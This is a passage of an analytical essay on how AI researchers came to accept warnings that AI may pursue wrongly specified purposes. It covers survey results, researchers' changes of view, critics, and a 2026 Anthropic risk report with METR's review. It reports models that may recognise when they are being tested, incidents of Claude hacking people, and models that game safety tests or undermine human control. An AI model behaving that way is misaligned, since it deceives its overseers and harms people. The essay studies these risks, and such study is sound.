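The basic argument had no missing step even in 1960. Someone who favors Stent will want to date the connections from 2016, because researchers then got a list of problems they could work on. But that comes close to saying that researchers took up the problem once they had a way to take it up, which is true of almost any problem.

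G3 is worse for Stent's theory. Its date of 2025 refers to AlphaEvolve's improvement to Gemini's training, which supports Good's claim about machine design (G2) better than it supports an explosion. Yet in 2016, 29 percent of researchers called the explosion argument likely to be correct, and another 21 percent gave it about even odds. They didn't need a connection in machine learning to take it seriously. Some may have picked "about even" because they didn't know, which would be reasonable, since nobody has built such machines.

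### What the surveys asked

For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them (21 percent) responded. For the 2023 survey, they contacted people who had published at six venues, and 2,778 (15 percent) responded. Most questions went to only some of the respondents.

For W3, respondents read Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want," and then said whether it pointed to an important problem. Russell is a Berkeley computer scientist who had worked with Andrew Ng on inferring rewards. For G3, respondents said whether AI could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years if it did nearly all research and development.

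| | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's argument points at an important problem | 39% | 54% |
| The problem is harder than others in AI | 33% | 57% |
| Society should give safety research more priority | 48% | 70% |
| Median chance that the explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% |

The relevant answer is "an important problem" in the published results for 2016 but "a very important problem" in those for 2023, so if anything the table understates the rise.

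The difference in how support for the two claims changed is better evidence for Stent than any of the dates. Between 2016 and 2023, W3 gained connections to the boat race, a theorem and the curve that Gao and colleagues measured, and support for it rose by 15 percentage points. G3 gained very few connections in machine learning, and its median response stayed in the same band in 2016, 2022 and 2023. If researchers had simply become more excited or more frightened about AI after ChatGPT appeared, support for both claims should have risen. But W3 also gained well-known advocates in those years, and the bands are wide enough to hide a modest change in support for G3.

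Both surveys may have missed some of the people most likely to disagree. In 2016, researchers who didn't respond had been in the field longer on average than those who did (11.1 years against 8.6) and had more citations. Grace and colleagues considered these differences small, but established scientists are the group Barber would expect to resist. The survey's supporters also included organizations already concerned about AI risk, such as the Future of Life Institute, though the invitation didn't mention the subject.

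Self-selection can greatly affect estimates on this topic. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a Harvard event, surveyed before it began, put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 50.5 percent on average. The researchers' average on nearly the same question in 2023 was 16.2 percent.

### Who made the connections?

Many of the people who connected W3 to machine learning already believed it. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, later co-founded a company whose stated purpose is to make AI safe. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who helped prove the theorem on omitted features, had been Russell's doctoral student. Apollo Research and Redwood Research exist largely to study dangers of this kind. So belief in W3 may have led people to make the connections, and it might have spread without those connections.

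Chargaff also turned to DNA because Avery's paper had impressed him, and nobody doubts his measurements for that reason. A proof by someone who already believed the warnings is as easy to check as anyone else's. Belief is more likely to bias what researchers choose to look for, since a team that sets out to find machines misbehaving will report more cases than a team that doesn't.

The best test would be a connection made by people who weren't trying to support a warning. The bicycle experiment, the 1999 proof about safe extra rewards and the 2000 work on inferring rewards all seem to qualify, but researchers did not widely accept the warnings for more than fifteen years after any of them. Russell co-wrote both the proof and the work on inferring rewards, yet by his own account he wasn't convinced that the danger was so important until 2013.

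That is a serious problem for the simple version of Stent's account, in which a connection is enough for acceptance. The scientists who supplied the missing steps for DNA were arguing about what genes are made of. In the 1990s, researchers published results about badly chosen rewards as advice on how to train programs, and apparently few readers took them as evidence about humanity's future.

### What people say changed their minds

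In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell traces his concern to David Lodge's comic novel *Small World*, in which a young man confuses a panel of literary theorists by asking what would follow if everyone agreed with them. Russell thought AI researchers should face a similar question, "What if you succeed?" He and Peter Norvig ended the 1995 edition of their textbook with a section on it but reached no firm conclusion. By the 2010 edition, he writes, many people had begun to worry, but they were "mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers". By 2013 he thought it was possibly the most important question facing humanity. Russell tells this story in the opening of *Human Compatible*, where he does not attribute his concern to any experiment or theorem.

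Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for work on reasoning under uncertainty, wrote that Russell's book had made him "a convert", which suggests that its argument changed his mind. Who made the argument also seems to have mattered to him, as Barber would have expected, because the next sentence of his endorsement contrasts Russell, a leading authority on AI, with "outside alarmists and futurists". But an endorsement is also an advertisement, and is expected to praise the author's credentials.

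Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, endorsed the same book and described its subject as machines that "do what we ask but not what we really intend", so he accepted W3 as a real problem when Russell's book was new. His alarm came later, and in 2023 he wrote that ChatGPT and its successors had changed his estimate of when machines might match people, from decades or even centuries to perhaps a few years or a couple of decades. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google that May to speak freely, gave a similar reason to *The New York Times*, saying he had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

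Bengio and Hinton changed their minds mainly about timing. A chatbot's abilities are weak evidence about whether a machine will pursue a badly stated purpose, but strong evidence about how soon that might matter. People can also be wrong about what persuaded them, and a few famous researchers aren't a representative sample of the field.

Real failures seem to have had more influence in 2026. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that a wave of incidents, together with apparently faster progress, led a number of researchers and industry leaders to want AI development slowed soon. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. Public attention surged at about the same time. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, date the surge to the days after 9 September,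 when Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic because AI might cause human extinction. This is closer to the pattern Stent described. But Anthropic's leaders, at least, had accepted Wiener's mechanism for years, and the incidents mostly made the problem more urgent.

### Accepting the mechanism without expecting a catastrophe

Between 2016 and 2023, the share of surveyed researchers who called the problem of wrong purposes important rose by more than a third, but their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 percent. The mean estimate fell from 14 percent in 2022 to 9 percent in 2023. Over the same year, the forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. So in the year Hinton and Bengio became frightened, the surveyed researchers came to expect such machines sooner but did not come to think they were more dangerous.

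Researchers accepted other parts of Wiener's warning too. In 2023, 82 percent thought it likely that some leading AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, and 69 percent expected them to surprise people frequently. Both expectations essentially match Wiener's claim that learning machines surprise their makers (W1). Of the eleven traits the survey listed, only "take actions to attain power" had a median below even odds.

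The exact figures for extinction are much less reliable than the answers about the mechanism. One group gave a median of 5 percent for the chance that future AI advances cause extinction or something similarly permanent. Another group gave 10 percent for the chance that this happens because people can't control advanced AI. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. Different people answered the two questions, but the groups were random, so the wording probably explains most of the difference.

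A median of 5 percent isn't reassuring, because few people would board an aircraft if the typical engineer put the chance of a crash at one in twenty. But it shows that a researcher can think Wiener was right about purposes and still expect things to go well.

### The case for dissent

Ben Goertzel, who has spent his career trying to build machines with general intelligence, is a useful critic because he agrees with Good about so much. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, accepts that machines could far surpass people and expects this to take well under 16 years once they reach human level. He complains that writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom argue that a terrible outcome is possible, then talk as if they had shown that it is likely. This criticism is still fair. For instance, the theorem on omitted features doesn't show how likely anyone is to leave such a machine running.

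Goertzel also objects that the danger applies to machines that maximize a reward, and that reward maximization is only one way to think about intelligence. This objection was more persuasive in 2015 than it is now, because companies have since started training their best models with rewards. But training a model with a reward doesn't necessarily make it aim for the reward, and the experiments on o3 and Olmo 3 had conflicting results about how often it does.

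The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known recent case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world about as slowly as electricity did, because organizations take decades to reorganize their work around a new technology. They argue that companies will want to see a system perform reliably in less important decisions before letting it make important ones. A machine that follows instructions too literally would fail in those early uses, long before it could do much damage. They also doubt that safety can come mainly from the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email usually can't detect whether the email is part of a fraud, so the defenses have to be elsewhere, such as in the recipient's email system.

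This is a good answer to Wiener's bottle factory example, because the owner would presumably try the program for a week before trusting it with the business. If it is right, failures should appear early and be small, as many have in games and evaluations.

But a trial run is useful only if the machine behaves the same way afterward, and the experiments on o3 give some reason to doubt that it will. Adoption can also be quick when companies use the AI they build. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's point that Claude now "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks, which Amodei defended as ordinary business. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about adoption in hospitals and banks but wrong about AI companies, and Good's argument requires quick adoption only at AI companies.

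### Low risk, for now

Anthropic accepts that its models are imperfectly aligned. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the expected harm from "known misalignment" is low and that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely. One limitation it lists is that models may recognize that they are being tested more often than the company believes. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, the company raised its rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low".

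Three members of METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewed that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report.

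The same people can consistently call the present risk low and be very worried about the next few years. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50 percent chance that a model has seriously wrong aims, and a 1 percent chance that a model with such aims could cause a catastrophe despite everyone's precautions. The risk is then 0.5 percent. If a later model is more capable and the second figure rises to 20 percent, the risk is 10 percent, although nobody has changed their mind about the mechanism.

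### Is the remaining dissent resistance?

Some of the resistance looks like what Barber described. In 2023, 55 percent of the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Specialists often think outsiders misunderstand their field, and they are often right. Financial interest is visible too. Mowshowitz mentions a letter to Congress in which Anthropic described incidents of Claude hacking people as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and not as evidence of wrong aims. The company later backed away from the letter. Anthropic sells the model, so it has an obvious reason to prefer that explanation, though the explanation may also be partly true.

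Professional standing explains less than Barber might have expected. Among researchers surveyed in 2016, neither seniority nor citation count predicted when they expected machines to outperform people at everything. The region where they were educated was a much better predictor. Researchers educated in Asia expected this in 30 years, and those educated in North America expected it in 74. The question was about timing, not danger, so the answers are only indirect evidence of how researchers received the warnings.

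Some dissenters may not know the arguments, which would make their dissent a result of neglect rather than resistance. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety.

Goertzel, Narayanan and Kapoor know the arguments well, but they dispute how likely the harm is and how carefully people will use the machines. Experts with far better access disagree in similar ways. METR reports that much of the confidential evidence on whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research could plausibly be read in several ways, and that researchers on both sides were quite unsure how to put it together. Cotra calls the science of loss of control "nascent". There is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a model may do well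 on the existing tests because its training taught it to game them.

Burck complained in 1964 that the warnings rested on supposition. Researchers have since answered him about the mechanism, but his complaint is mostly correct today about the chance of catastrophe, and METR's reviewers would accept a good part of it.
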